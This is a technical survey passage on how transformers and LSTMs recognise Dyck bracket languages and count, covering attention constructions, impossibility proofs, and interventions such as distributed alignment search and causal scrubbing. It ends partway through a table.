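An entangled mechanism is an unconvincing explanation for the failure on Dyck-(1,3) because the network is so small. It has one layer, one head and 16 dimensions, like the one for Dyck-(1,2). Even before pruning, the D-RASP program for a transformer with one layer and one head is only 13 lines long. Layer normalisation might be part of a simple counter in this network. The difference that one bracket makes to the average shrinks as 1/n, and dividing a vector by its standard deviation can cancel this shrinkage, while multiplying by a fixed number cannot.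 The extraction results don't show whether the network works this way. If it does, it has a short and understandable procedure that D-RASP cannot express.

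## How a transformer finds the matching bracket

A transformer can compute the depth by averaging, but with two or more bracket types it also has to find the top of the stack. Yao and colleagues give two constructions for this. One uses the depth as an address, and the other cancels matched pairs layer by layer.

### Depth as an address

Depth lookup takes two layers and relies on the fact that, when a correctly nested string is at depth d, the stack top is the latest opening bracket that brought the depth to d. That bracket must still be open, because closing it would have lowered the depth to d − 1, and returning to d would have required a later opening bracket. Any brackets opened after it were deeper and are already closed.

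In this construction, each token's vector contains a binary code for its bracket type, a bit o that is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones, its position i divided by the length n, and two numbers for the depth. The start marker counts as an opening bracket at depth 0. The first layer averages the brackets, as described in the last section, to get the depth divided by the position, d/i.

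This number can't identify a depth yet, because the same depth gives a different number at every position. Layer normalisation removes the dependence on position. The feed-forward step forms the pair (D + 2 − d)/i and d/i, and normalisation rescales the pair to a fixed length, so the 1/i cancels. With a depth limit D of 2, a token at depth 1 has the pair (0.3, 0.1) at position 10 and (0.003, 0.001) at position 1,000. Both become (0.949, 0.316). Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the construction stores each number alongside its negative to keep the mean at zero. Each depth d now has its own direction, u(d). The dot product of two directions is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they are not.

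In the second layer, position i gives each position j up to and including itself the score

20D² · u(d_i) · u(d_j) + 2o_j + j/n

A token at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points, a closing bracket misses out on 2, and position adds at most 1. The highest score therefore goes to an opening bracket at the current depth, and if there are several, to the latest. After "([]", the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the network is looking for an opening bracket at depth 1:

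| Token | Depth | Depth term | Opening bracket | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 75.9 | 2 | 0.25 | 78.1 |
| ( | 1 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 | 82.5 |
| [ | 2 | 71.6 | 2 | 0.75 | 74.3 |
| ] | 1 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 81.0 |

The "(" gets the highest attention score, so the attention head copies its type and the network predicts ")" as the legal closing bracket. The network also allows another opening bracket if the depth is below D. At depth 0, the start marker gets the highest score, so the network predicts that the string may end.

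The construction assumes *hard attention*, in which the head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight across tokens. With the scores in the table, "(" would get about 81% of the weight. Two opening brackets at the same depth are harder to separate. After "[](", the scores of "[" and "(" differ by only 2/n, or 0.003 in a string of 700 tokens. To pick out one of them, soft attention has to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than n.

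### Before or after the pop

The "matching bracket" can mean two different things, and attention maps are easy to misread without knowing which one a paper intends. To predict the next symbol, a closing bracket must disregard its own partner and find the bracket that is now on top. To check a complete string, it must find its own partner and compare the types. Yao and colleagues adapt depth lookup to this second task with a third layer, and each closing bracket then searches for the depth just before it instead of the depth just after. On "([])", the attention goes to:

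| Token | When predicting the next symbol | When checking the string |
|---|---|---|
| ( | itself | not needed |
| [ | itself | not needed |
| ] | ( | [ |
| ) | start marker | ( |

In terms of a stack, the pop comes first in the middle column, and in the last column the lookup comes first.

### Cancelling pairs from the inside out

The cancellation method uses D + 1 layers of hard attention. Each token has one bit that records whether it has been matched and another that records an error. In each of the first D layers, three attention heads read the token itself, the nearest unmatched token to its left and the nearest unmatched token to its right. The left head gives token j the score j/n, minus 1 if it is already matched, so every unmatched token scores higher than every matched one.

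An opening bracket then looks at its neighbour on the right, and a closing bracket at its neighbour on the left. If one is opening and the other closing, the layer marks them as matched when their types agree and as an error when they don't. If both are opening or both are closing, they wait for the next layer. On "([]())", which has depth 2, the states are:

| | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
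| After layer 1 | waiting | matched | matched | matched | matched | waiting |
| After layer 2 | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched |

In the third layer, the last token attends to any token that has an error or no partner. There is none here, so the network accepts the string. On "([)]", the first layer already finds an error, because ")" comes directly after "[". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the same procedure for Dyck-(1,2), where it needs no layer normalisation.

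Since the heads attend in both directions, this method suits a network that reads the whole string before answering. Yao and colleagues adapt it to next-symbol prediction by adding a final token to represent the missing symbol, but the other tokens still need to attend to tokens on their right. An ordinary language model has a *causal mask*, which blocks attention to later tokens. A two-layer network with a causal mask that handles ten levels of nesting can't be using this method.

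### What the lookup costs

For Dyck-(20,10), depth lookup needs five bits for the bracket type, one for opening or closing, one number for the position and two for the depth. That makes nine numbers per token in each layer, plus a few for intermediate results, compared with 140 units in the slot-based LSTM. In general, the width grows with log k and does not depend on the depth limit D, while a recurrent network with fixed precision needs memory proportional to D log k. Cancellation is just as narrow, but it uses more layers for deeper strings, so its total memory per token also grows with D.

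This comparison makes the transformer look somewhat more efficient than it is. The LSTM stores 140 numbers however long the string is, whereas the transformer stores nine for every token in each layer, or 6,300 per layer for a string of 700 tokens. The transformer also compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its running time grows with the square of the string's length, while the LSTM's grows in proportion to the length.

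The numbers must also become more precise as strings get longer. Telling 1,000 positions apart takes 10 bits, and telling a million apart takes 20. Yao and colleagues proved that hard-attention transformers need this logarithmic growth even when brackets nest at most two deep. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) finds a related boundary between depths 1 and 2. A temporal logic it uses to analyse these networks can define Dyck-(1,1), where opening and closing brackets alternate, but not Dyck-(1,2).

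### How this differs from a stack

Depth lookup gives the same answers as a stack, but it never pushes or pops anything. After "([]", a stack holds only "(". The transformer keeps the vectors for "[" unchanged, and it attends to "(" instead only because the current depth is 1. At the next symbol, it recomputes the depth from all the tokens and searches them all again, without using the result of its last search.

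This affects how errors spread. If a recurrent network pops the wrong item, its stack stays wrong. If a transformer's lookup selects the wrong bracket at one position, the search at the next position can still succeed. No single position holds the whole stack, either. After "([", the second layer has fetched "[" but not "(". Replacing its output at that position with the output from "[(" would change only the next prediction, whereas in a recurrent network the swapped contents would carry over to later symbols.

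Li, White and colleagues (2024) built a stack into attention in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*. Each position has a pointer to the token on top of the stack. A push points it at the current token, and a third operation leaves it unchanged. To pop, the network goes to the token on top and copies the pointer from the position just before it. On "([]", the pointer moves to "(", then to "[". At "]", the network goes to "[" and copies the pointer from the position before it, which points to "(". The network doesn't need to track the nesting depth. But each pointer depends on earlier ones, so the network must compute them one at a time, which makes it much slower than an ordinary transformer.

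### What trained transformers attend to

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, looked for this kind of lookup in trained networks. Their transformers had two layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions. They trained on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with the same next-symbol task and all-or-nothing scoring as in the earlier experiments. One version saw a start marker before each string and the other did not. Each cell gives the percentage correct on strings of 76–100 symbols, then on strings of 102–126:

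| Language | Transformer, no start marker | Transformer, start marker | LSTM, no start marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 / 98.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 |
| Dyck-2 | 14.5 / under 1 | 93.3 / 58.8 | 88.3 / 73.2 |
| Dyck-3 | 32.6 / 5.5 | 93.2 / 66.9 | 85.2 / 65.1 |
| Dyck-4 | 42.9 / 9.1 | 93.8 / 72.4 | 78.9 / 60.2 |

The start marker greatly helped the transformers and slightly hurt the LSTMs on the languages with several bracket types. In depth lookup, it gives the transformer a position to attend to when no bracket is open. The transformers also did better with more bracket types, while the LSTMs did worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that transformers benefit from the simpler strings in the training sets for languages with more bracket types, since some of these strings use only a few of the available types.

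The test used an ordinary stack, run alongside the network, to compare the attention with a stack. Each closing bracket first popped its match off the stack. If any brackets were still open, at least one head in the second layer had to give its highest weight from that closing bracket to the new stack top. In "([])", for example, the "]" should attend to "(". A string was *compatible* only if every such closing bracket passed.

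With a start marker, every string was compatible at the training lengths, and most remained compatible at somewhat greater lengths. In one Dyck-2 example, the third head attended to the stack top throughout, and the last bracket attended to the start marker. Without a start marker, almost no Dyck-2 strings were compatible, even at lengths of 40 to 50 symbols, where the network's predictions were almost perfect. So a transformer can learn the task at its training lengths without any head that attends to the stack top in this way.

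For the networks with a start marker, the correlation between compatibility and accuracy across lengths of 50 to 100 symbols was about 0.9 or higher. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both figures fall as strings get longer, which alone would produce a high correlation. It would be more informative to know whether the network got the incompatible strings wrong and the compatible ones right. The experiment also didn't alter the attention to test whether the predictions depended on it. Later work did this with attention knockout.

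Yao and colleagues point out that depth lookup would explain the attention to the stack top. It would also explain why that attention pattern becomes less regular in deeper strings, because the network has to learn a separate direction for each depth. Even very small networks can implement the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on Dyck-(20,10), and these correctly predicted 98.2% to 100% of long-distance closing brackets.

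### Why Hahn's impossibility results don't rule this out

A year before these experiments, Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle Dyck languages for every input length. The paper gives one result for hard attention and one for soft attention.

With hard attention, each head reads only one position. Hahn shows that, for any given network, fixing a small share of the symbols in a long string can draw nearly all the attention to those symbols. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not depend on the string's length. The proof removes the layers one at a time, fixing more symbols at each step.

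To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")", then fixes up to another tenth to capture the attention. In a string of 1,000 symbols, this leaves at least 500 free, and they can make the string balanced or unbalanced. If c is 50, at least 450 of them don't affect the output, so the network must give the same answer for some balanced and some unbalanced strings. The argument doesn't work for a^n b^n, because a single a in the second half makes a string invalid, and one head can search for one.

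In a transformer with soft attention and fixed weights, attention scores stay within a fixed range, so no token can keep a large share of the attention as the string grows. A token that scores 5 points more than each of the others gets 75% of the attention among 50 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. Hahn proves that changing one symbol, other than the last, changes the final activation by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the length of the string. In Dyck-2, changing one "(" to "[" can reverse which closing bracket is correct. In very long strings, this change hardly affects the network's output, and in such cases its choice between the two closing brackets is no better than chance.

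This second result limits how good the network's probabilities can be but not how often its top choice is right, because the correct answer can be the top choice even when its probability is only slightly higher than that of any alternative. Hahn noted that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

These results rest on assumptions that Yao and colleagues' constructions do not meet. For hard attention, limiting the depth is enough to avoid Hahn's theorem, because the strings in his proof have n symbols and begin with n/5 opening brackets. With a depth limit of 10, no string longer than 50 symbols can begin that way. Extra precision would not have helped, since Hahn's theorem for hard attention holds even with unlimited precision.

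The constructions for soft attention rely on quantities that grow with the length n of the string. Multiplying the attention scores by a larger factor for longer strings can let one token keep nearly all the attention. The numbers need more digits as n grows, so that small differences are not rounded away. Layer normalisation also breaks Hahn's smoothness assumption because it divides by the size of the vector. When the vector shrinks as 1/n, normalisation can magnify a small difference by a factor of about n.

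With these tools, depth lookup also works for Dyck-k without a depth limit. The network uses n instead of D to turn depths into directions, so it needs n as an extra input. The gap between neighbouring depths can then be as small as about 1/(10n²), and Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution. The position of the normalisation step also seems to matter in trained networks. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), two-layer transformers that normalised their activations after a processing step generalised better to longer strings of bounded Dyck languages.

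### Position encodings and longer strings

Depth lookup needs a position encoding only to find the latest of several brackets at the same depth, so a single number that rises along the string is enough. Yao and colleagues compared such a number with the two usual encodings, sine waves and learned vectors, in one-head transformers trained on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols. The number was i/6000 at position i in every string, so it did not reveal the string's length. With two or more layers, all three encodings gave almost perfect accuracy on closing brackets at the training lengths, but only the single number did so on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. The learned vectors had received no training for positions beyond 700, and the network had not been trained on the sine-wave values for those positions.

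The transformer also needed less memory in practice. It needed a width of 30 to get more than 95% of closing brackets right on the longer strings, while the LSTM needed 50. In 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and depth limits of up to 15, two-layer transformers with at most 50 dimensions scored above 94% on longer strings. LSTMs of the same sizes scored below 80% on the three most demanding languages. The slot-based construction would need 300 units for the largest of these languages, so it could not have fit in the LSTMs.

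These scores are more lenient than Ebrahimi and colleagues'. If a network gets 99% of closing brackets right and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 40% of strings with 50 closing brackets.

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can process Dyck-k without position encodings. With a causal mask, attention spread equally over the visible symbols gives the start marker a weight of 1/i at position i, as in the last section, and this reveals the position. The first layer turns this weight into a direction that differs at every position, the second computes the depth, and the third fetches the matching bracket. Three layers are enough to predict the next symbol at any depth, with a width that grows as log k. Checking complete strings takes five layers, because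 the network has to match every closing bracket with its partner and then check that every match succeeded. The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers.

In Hayakawa and Sato's experiments on Dyck-8, transformers with position encodings were more accurate than those without at the training lengths, up to 700 symbols, but on strings of 701 to 840 symbols their accuracy dropped sharply, while that of transformers without encodings dropped only slightly. Unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues, Hayakawa and Sato found no noticeable benefit from the start marker. They also prove that a causal mask can create a substitute for the marker if the first two symbols differ. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Hayakawa and Sato measured only whether the network chose the right type of closing bracket. They did not count mistakes about whether the string may end, which the start marker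 should help to prevent.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran a much harder test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* and got worse results. They trained transformers of three sizes with nine types of position encoding on inputs of size 8 to 32, then tested them at sizes up to 256. To pass, a network had to get at least 90% of its answers entirely correct. Some networks passed on Dyck-1 without a depth limit, but none passed on Dyck-2, with or without a limit. Dyck-2 with a depth limit counts as easy under every theory they compared that applies to it.

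One of these theories is C-RASP, the counting language from the last section. Altabaa and colleagues prove that it can express Dyck-(k,D), so in this case the existence of a C-RASP program did not predict length generalization. The proof also shows that a transformer could solve the task without lookup. For example, it could keep separate counts of opening and closing brackets for each type at each depth. In "([]", there is one opening round bracket at depth 1 and no closing one, so the next closing bracket must be ")". Dyck-(20,10) would require 200 pairs of counts.

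### Other context-free languages

Brackets are an easy case because the depth is enough to identify each bracket's partner. For other context-free languages, a network may have to consider many ways of dividing a string into parts. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, prove that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it can repeat some of its layers and use blank padding tokens as working space. For a string of N symbols, the repetitions grow as log N and the padding tokens as N⁶ (a trillion for 100 symbols). If the grammar gives every string at most one structure, N³ tokens (a million for 100 symbols) are enough, but the repetitions grow as (log N)².

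Hayakawa and Sato's construction shows that a transformer can recognize Dyck-k without repetition or padding, but trained transformers still fall well short of that. When Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to classify whole strings, the best of five with a fixed number of layers reached 83% accuracy on Dyck-2, and repetition and padding together raised this to 87%. On Dyck-1, where averaging would be enough, accuracy was 85% without repetition and padding and 86% with both.

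## Interventions on counts

Correlations between activations and depth, and plots of an LSTM's memory, suggest that trained networks count, but they don't show that a network uses the count it appears to hold. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested whether a network uses its count by moving a count from one run into another and checking whether the network then behaved as if it had counted to the new number.

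### The task and three candidate programs

Their task is close to a^n b^n. The network reads a start marker, some demonstration tokens (D) and a trigger token (T). It must then produce as many response tokens (R) as there were D's, followed by an end marker. For example, the correct continuation of "D D D T" is "R R R end". The number of D's ranged from 1 to 20, and the researchers left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could still handle them.

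The task had three versions. In the Multi-Object version, each D is one of three different tokens. In the Single-Object version, there is only one kind of D. In the Same-Object version, a single token serves as both D and R, so only the trigger shows which half of the sequence the network is in. Grant and colleagues trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers, and analysed only networks that got more than 99% of sequences right.

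At least three programs solve the task:

| Program | What it holds after "D D D T R" | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One count (Up-Down) | 2 | the count reaches 0 |
| Two counts (Up-Up) | 3 demonstrations, 1 response | the counts are equal |
| Recomputed sum | no running total; adds +1 +1 +1 −1 afresh | the sum is 0 |

All three also keep track of the phase, meaning whether the trigger has appeared yet.

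### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread its count over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to look for a variable along any set of directions instead of testing groups of units one by one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies it as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher first chooses a program and then searches the network for the program's variables.

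The search learns a rotation Q, which describes the hidden vector h in terms of new perpendicular axes. The researcher assigns some of these axes to the variable. A matrix P, with ones on the diagonal for those axes and zeros everywhere else, picks them out. To move the variable from a source run into a target run, the researcher replaces the target's hidden vector with

h_new = Q⁻¹((I − P) Q h_target + P Q h_source)

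The new vector has the source's values on the chosen axes and the target's values on all the others. Suppose the source has read "D D D" and the target has read "D T R":

| | Source | Target | Target after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Phase | demonstration | response | response |
| Correct continuation | depends on when T comes | end | R R R end |

The target run was about to stop, but if the chosen axes hold only the count, it should now produce three more responses. Under the two-count program, the copied variable is instead the number of demonstrations. Copying a value of 3 into a run that has already produced one response should therefore lead to only two more.

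Grant and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 such swaps. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted Q until the network's outputs matched the program's. They trained a separate Q for each variable and tested it on new swaps. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every remaining response token and the end marker right.

### One count in most recurrent networks

The table shows the percentage of successful swaps. For the two-count program, the variable is the number of demonstrations.

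| Network | Program | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | one count | 94.6 | 90.8 | 37.0 |
| GRU | two counts | 48.1 | 60.6 | 25.0 |
| LSTM | one count | 99.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | two counts | 54.2 | 40.9 | 86.0 |

When D and R are different tokens, the one-count program clearly fits better. In a Multi-Object GRU, the count is also visible in the two directions along which the hidden state varies most. The state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line.

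The Same-Object GRUs fit neither program. In the one GRU that the researchers plotted, the state jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, then moves in the same direction as before at a speed that depends on the number of D's. Grant and colleagues therefore tried a fourth program, which covers a fixed distance of 20 during the response, in steps of 4 after five D's and steps of 2 after ten. It reached only 58.1%.

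Multi-Object GRUs became accurate at the task at about the same point in training as swaps began to work on them. If the networks had first learned a separate solution for each number and merged them later, the swaps should have begun to work later than the networks became accurate.

### Two neurons that look like counters

In an LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two neurons followed the count closely. Copying their activity from one run to another produced the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no regular pattern, such as always being off by one. In the same network, swapping activity along a single learned direction that drew on all the units succeeded 82.6% of the time.

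Weiss et al. and Suzgun et al. identified counters in LSTMs from plots of individual memory entries. The failed swap is a reason to be careful with such plots, but it doesn't refute those findings, since the networks and tasks were different. The swap may have failed because both neurons belonged to the LSTM's hidden state, in which case it would have left any counter in the memory cell untouched.

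### Graded errors and the limits of a GRU

In a Multi-Object GRU, the swaps became gradually less reliable as the counts grew and as the gap between the source's and target's counts widened. Grant and colleagues call the variable "graded" because it behaves partly like a position on a continuous scale. They point out that small counts are also more common in the training data, since a network that counts to 20 passes through every smaller number on the way. Small counts are also more common in the swaps used to train Q, so some of the errors may come from the alignment rather than the network.

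A count variable in a GRU does not contradict the earlier finding that GRUs cannot count without limit, since their values must stay between −1 and 1. This task only requires counts from 0 to 20 in two phases, so a finite-state machine with 42 states is enough, and a GRU can fit 21 distinguishable levels into a bounded range. The four numbers left out of training all lie between numbers the network had seen, so they test interpolation rather than extrapolation. Weiss and colleagues' GRU made its first reported error at n = 39, well beyond the range of this experiment.

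### When one count and two counts both fit

To make sense of the Same-Object GRUs, Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible linear map, whose axes don't have to be perpendicular in the network's original space. The success rates rose to:

| Network | Program | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | one count | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GRU | two counts | 91.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
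| LSTM | one count | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LSTM | two counts | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

Both programs now exceed 95% in every case but one, the two-count program in Multi-Object GRUs. Grant and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the single count is the difference between the other two. That explains how a network with two counts could match the one-count program, but not the reverse. A network that stored only the difference would be in the same state after "D D T R" and "D D D T R R", so no map could recover the number of D's. The high scores for the two-count program therefore suggest that these networks also retain some information about how many D's or R's there have been.

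The network doesn't have to use this trace. A network could keep two numbers in its state, the responses still to come (c) and the responses already produced (r), with only c determining when it stops. After "D T R" its state (c, r) is (0, 1), and after "D D D" it is (3, 0). The number of demonstrations is c + r, which is 1 in the first run and 3 in the second. A linear map can treat this sum as one axis and r as the other. Setting the sum to 3 while keeping r at 1 makes c equal to 2, so the network produces two more responses, as the two-count program predicts.

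A rotation can't do this. If we swap only the component along the diagonal, which represents the sum c + r, (0, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the network produces one more response instead of two. No other single direction works for every pair of runs. This is why the rotation results favour the one-count program so strongly.

But whether the axes are perpendicular depends on the scale on which the network stores each number, so perpendicularity is not a decisive test. If the imaginary network stored 100r instead of r, its behavior would not change, but a swap along a slightly tilted direction would transfer the number of demonstrations almost perfectly. Both descriptions of this network are correct, but the one-count description is simpler because it predicts everything the network does from c alone.

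A stricter comparison limits the variable to a single axis of the linear map. In Multi-Object GRUs, the one-count program then scores 94.4%, while swaps of the number of demonstrations score 75.8%. In LSTMs the two scores are nearly equal, at 92.4% and 91.2%. Even with the linear map, some programs fit worse than others. The program that covers a fixed distance reached 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU, both below the one-count program.

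More flexible maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that different inputs always produce different activations. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached a perfect score even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so testing on new inputs provides some protection. Still, a high score means little unless the map's complexity is limited.

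Swaps can also create activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, including a version of distributed alignment search. The difference is often harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. But an artificial activation could also trigger a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and the output might still match the hypothesis. Grant, Han and colleagues propose adding a penalty during the search to keep swapped activations close to natural ones.

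### Why shallow transformers recompute the count

In the transformers, by contrast, swaps of a running count succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time. Swaps of a single token's value, which test the program that recomputes the sum, succeeded much more often. In Multi-Object transformers without position encodings, they succeeded 88.2% of the time. For example, after "D D D T R R" the sum is 1, so the network should produce one more response. Changing the last R's contribution from −1 to +1 raises the sum to 3, so the network should instead produce three more.

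The success rate was 80.0% for transformers with rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. These networks could partly rely on position, because the trigger always comes later when there are more D's. When Grant and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens among the D's to break this link, the success rate rose to 93.5%.

They also replaced the first layer's entire output at a response token with the output from another run. These transformers have two layers, so the second layer's attention is the last step that can move information between positions. If the network passed a running count from one token to the next, the replaced vector would have to contain it, and the network would continue with the other run's count. Instead, the rotary transformers continued the original sequence correctly 96.4% of the time, or 94.9% with the meaningless tokens.

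This shows that later positions don't build on the count at an earlier one, but the earlier position may still have had a count. A transformer could compute the depth at every position, use it there for one prediction, and compute it again at the next. That would also fit the low scores for the running count, because a swap succeeded only if it changed the whole continuation.

Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer with too few layers can't update a running count from one position to the next. They assume that the count at each position can be computed only from the finished count at the previous position, which an earlier layer must have produced. Each layer then extends the count by one position. With 20 D's, the last response is at position 41, counting the start marker as position 0, so the count needs 41 layers to reach it. But the assumption excludes the averaging method,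 in which one attention layer gathers all the tokens at once. The proof therefore rules out step-by-step updating in a shallow transformer, but not an accurate count at every position.

For a one-layer transformer without position encodings, the researchers could intervene directly on the sum. Adding a second copy of an R's contribution to the attention average should make the network stop one response earlier, and such edits moved the end marker to the predicted place every time. In this architecture, however, the edit has exactly the same effect as inserting another R into the input, so any network that counts accurately would pass this test.

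### Depth in transformers trained on Shuffle-k

Shuffle-k requires a separate count for each bracket type. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) looked for these counts in one-layer transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They trained a probe for each bracket type to predict its depth from the network's final activations. Even linear probes were accurate, while probes trained on randomised depths did little better than chance. As a further check, they compiled a hand-written Dyck-1 program into a transformer and were able to recover the depth there with probes too.

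The probes were more accurate for languages with more bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to each depth changing less often. Another likely reason is that each depth stays closer to zero, which makes it easier to guess. The randomised comparison may not have corrected for this. Singh reports a gap of 85.8 percentage points between the real and the randomised probe for one bracket type in Shuffle-6, so the randomised probe can't have scored above 14.2%. Always guessing the most common depth would almost certainly score higher than that on strings of at most 50 symbols with six bracket types.

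Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the network uses these depths. Singh ablated the depth directions to test whether it does. After the ablation, the network got almost no Shuffle-6 string entirely correct, but its accuracy on individual predictions fell much less. Whole-string accuracy can collapse without the network losing most of its information about depth. In a string with 50 predictions, 90% accuracy on each would leave only about 0.5% of strings entirely correct if the errors were independent.

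Singh's comparison with random directions is weak. The activations have 64 dimensions, so removing a random direction eliminates on average only 1/64 of the signal along any particular direction, including the ones the network needs.

Singh takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the network has no backup encoding of depth. But the edit was made at the final activations, so it tests only what the output layer reads. Only a fixed linear readout follows the edit, so a backup in an earlier layer could not have corrected the output.

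### Changing a count in mid-network

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, edited a count early in a transformer and ran the remaining layers. Their task uses four symbols: a, b and an inverse of each. The symbol a raises a count X by 1 and its inverse lowers it by 1, like opening and closing brackets, except that X can go below zero. Each b adds X to a total Z, and each inverse of b subtracts it. The final Z is 2 for aab, 1 for aba and 0 for baa, so predicting Z requires the value of X at each b. Their four-layer transformers predicted both counts and the total correctly about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100.

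In one of these networks, a linear probe on the first layer's output recovered the count X exactly after rounding in every tested case. In each of the three networks, a single probe on the second layer's output worked well at positions from 16 to 100. Both X and X divided by the position were easy to read from that output, so the probes don't show whether the network represents the count as a total or as an average.

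Zhang and Li estimated how the first layer's attention output changes when X rises by 1, then added or subtracted twice that change at position 64. If the rest of the network responds to this as it would to a change in X, an increase should raise the predicted Z when the current symbol is b and lower it when the symbol is the inverse of b. The average effects had the expected signs. When Zhang and Li edited two positions together, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

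However, the edit did not behave like a clean change to the count. Adding 2 to X in this way should raise the network's own prediction of X by 2, but the prediction rose by about 0.001 in two of the three networks and by 0.18 in the third. The direction affects how the network computes Z but has little effect on the information from which the network predicts X, so Zhang and Li do not claim to have isolated the count as the cause.

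### Whether "stack" is the right word

Singh and Tiwari et al. both describe the depths as stack representations. Tiwari et al. also point out that k counters are enough for Shuffle-k and that each stack's depth equals the value of the matching counter. No experiment on the depths alone could distinguish a stack that holds only one kind of bracket from a counter.

"Per-type depth" describes the findings more accurately than "stack", which suggests a memory for order that Shuffle-k doesn't need. In Shuffle-2, the same symbols can legally follow "([" and "[(", and this remains true if the same symbols are added to both. A network with a true stack would still distinguish the two strings, but one with counters could treat them as identical. Probes for the depth of each bracket type can't distinguish between these two cases.

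The word "counter" can mislead if it suggests a stored number that goes up and down, which a one-layer transformer doesn't have. The distinction between depth and a stack has practical consequences in languages where order matters. In transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10), Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions with almost no effect on the choice of closing bracket.

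## Interventions on depth, stack top and balance checks

Depth alone shows whether a string with one bracket type is balanced. The string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the closing ones must not outnumber the opening ones at any point. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests a full account of how one small transformer checks these two conditions.

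### A transformer that classifies whole strings

The transformer had three layers with two heads each. It had no causal mask, so each position could attend to both earlier and later ones. It read strings of up to 40 brackets and gave its answer at the start marker. The training set included some strings that had fooled other models, but the researchers analysed only random strings, of which about 26% were balanced. The transformer was right on 99.99% of the random strings.

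According to the hypothesis, the transformer averages brackets, much like the next-symbol networks described earlier, but from right to left. At each position it computes the proportion of opening brackets from there to the end of the string:

| String | From 1st bracket | From 2nd | From 3rd | From 4th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | balanced |
|)) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails the totals check |
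|)( | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | fails the depth check |

The totals check requires the first proportion to be exactly 0.5, and the depth check requires every proportion to be at most 0.5. Reading from the right gives the same result as reading from the left, because if the totals are equal and the end of the string has more opening than closing brackets, the part before it must have more closing than opening ones.

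The researchers assigned each step to particular components:

| Component | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Averaging head, layer 1 | computes the proportion at each position |
| Feed-forward steps, layers 1 and 2 | turn the proportions into pass or fail |
| Two totals heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3 | copy the result of the totals check from the first bracket to the start marker |
| Depth head, layer 3 | passes on any failure of the depth check, at whatever position it occurs |

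### Causal scrubbing, step by step

An interchange intervention changes a variable and tests whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. The broadest version of the hypothesis concerns only the last step, in which the two totals heads and the depth head pass their results to the output. Its test works like this:

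1. Draw a reference string, such as "(())", and note the correct answer, in this case "balanced". This string never goes through the network.
2. For each totals head, draw another string with the same result on the totals check, and record the head's output on that string.
3. Do the same for the depth head with a string that has the same result on the depth check.
4. Take the contributions of all other components from a random string.
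5. Combine these outputs, let the network finish its computation, and compare its answer with the correct answer for the reference string.

One draw might look like this:

| Component | What has to match "(())" | String drawn |
|---|---|---|
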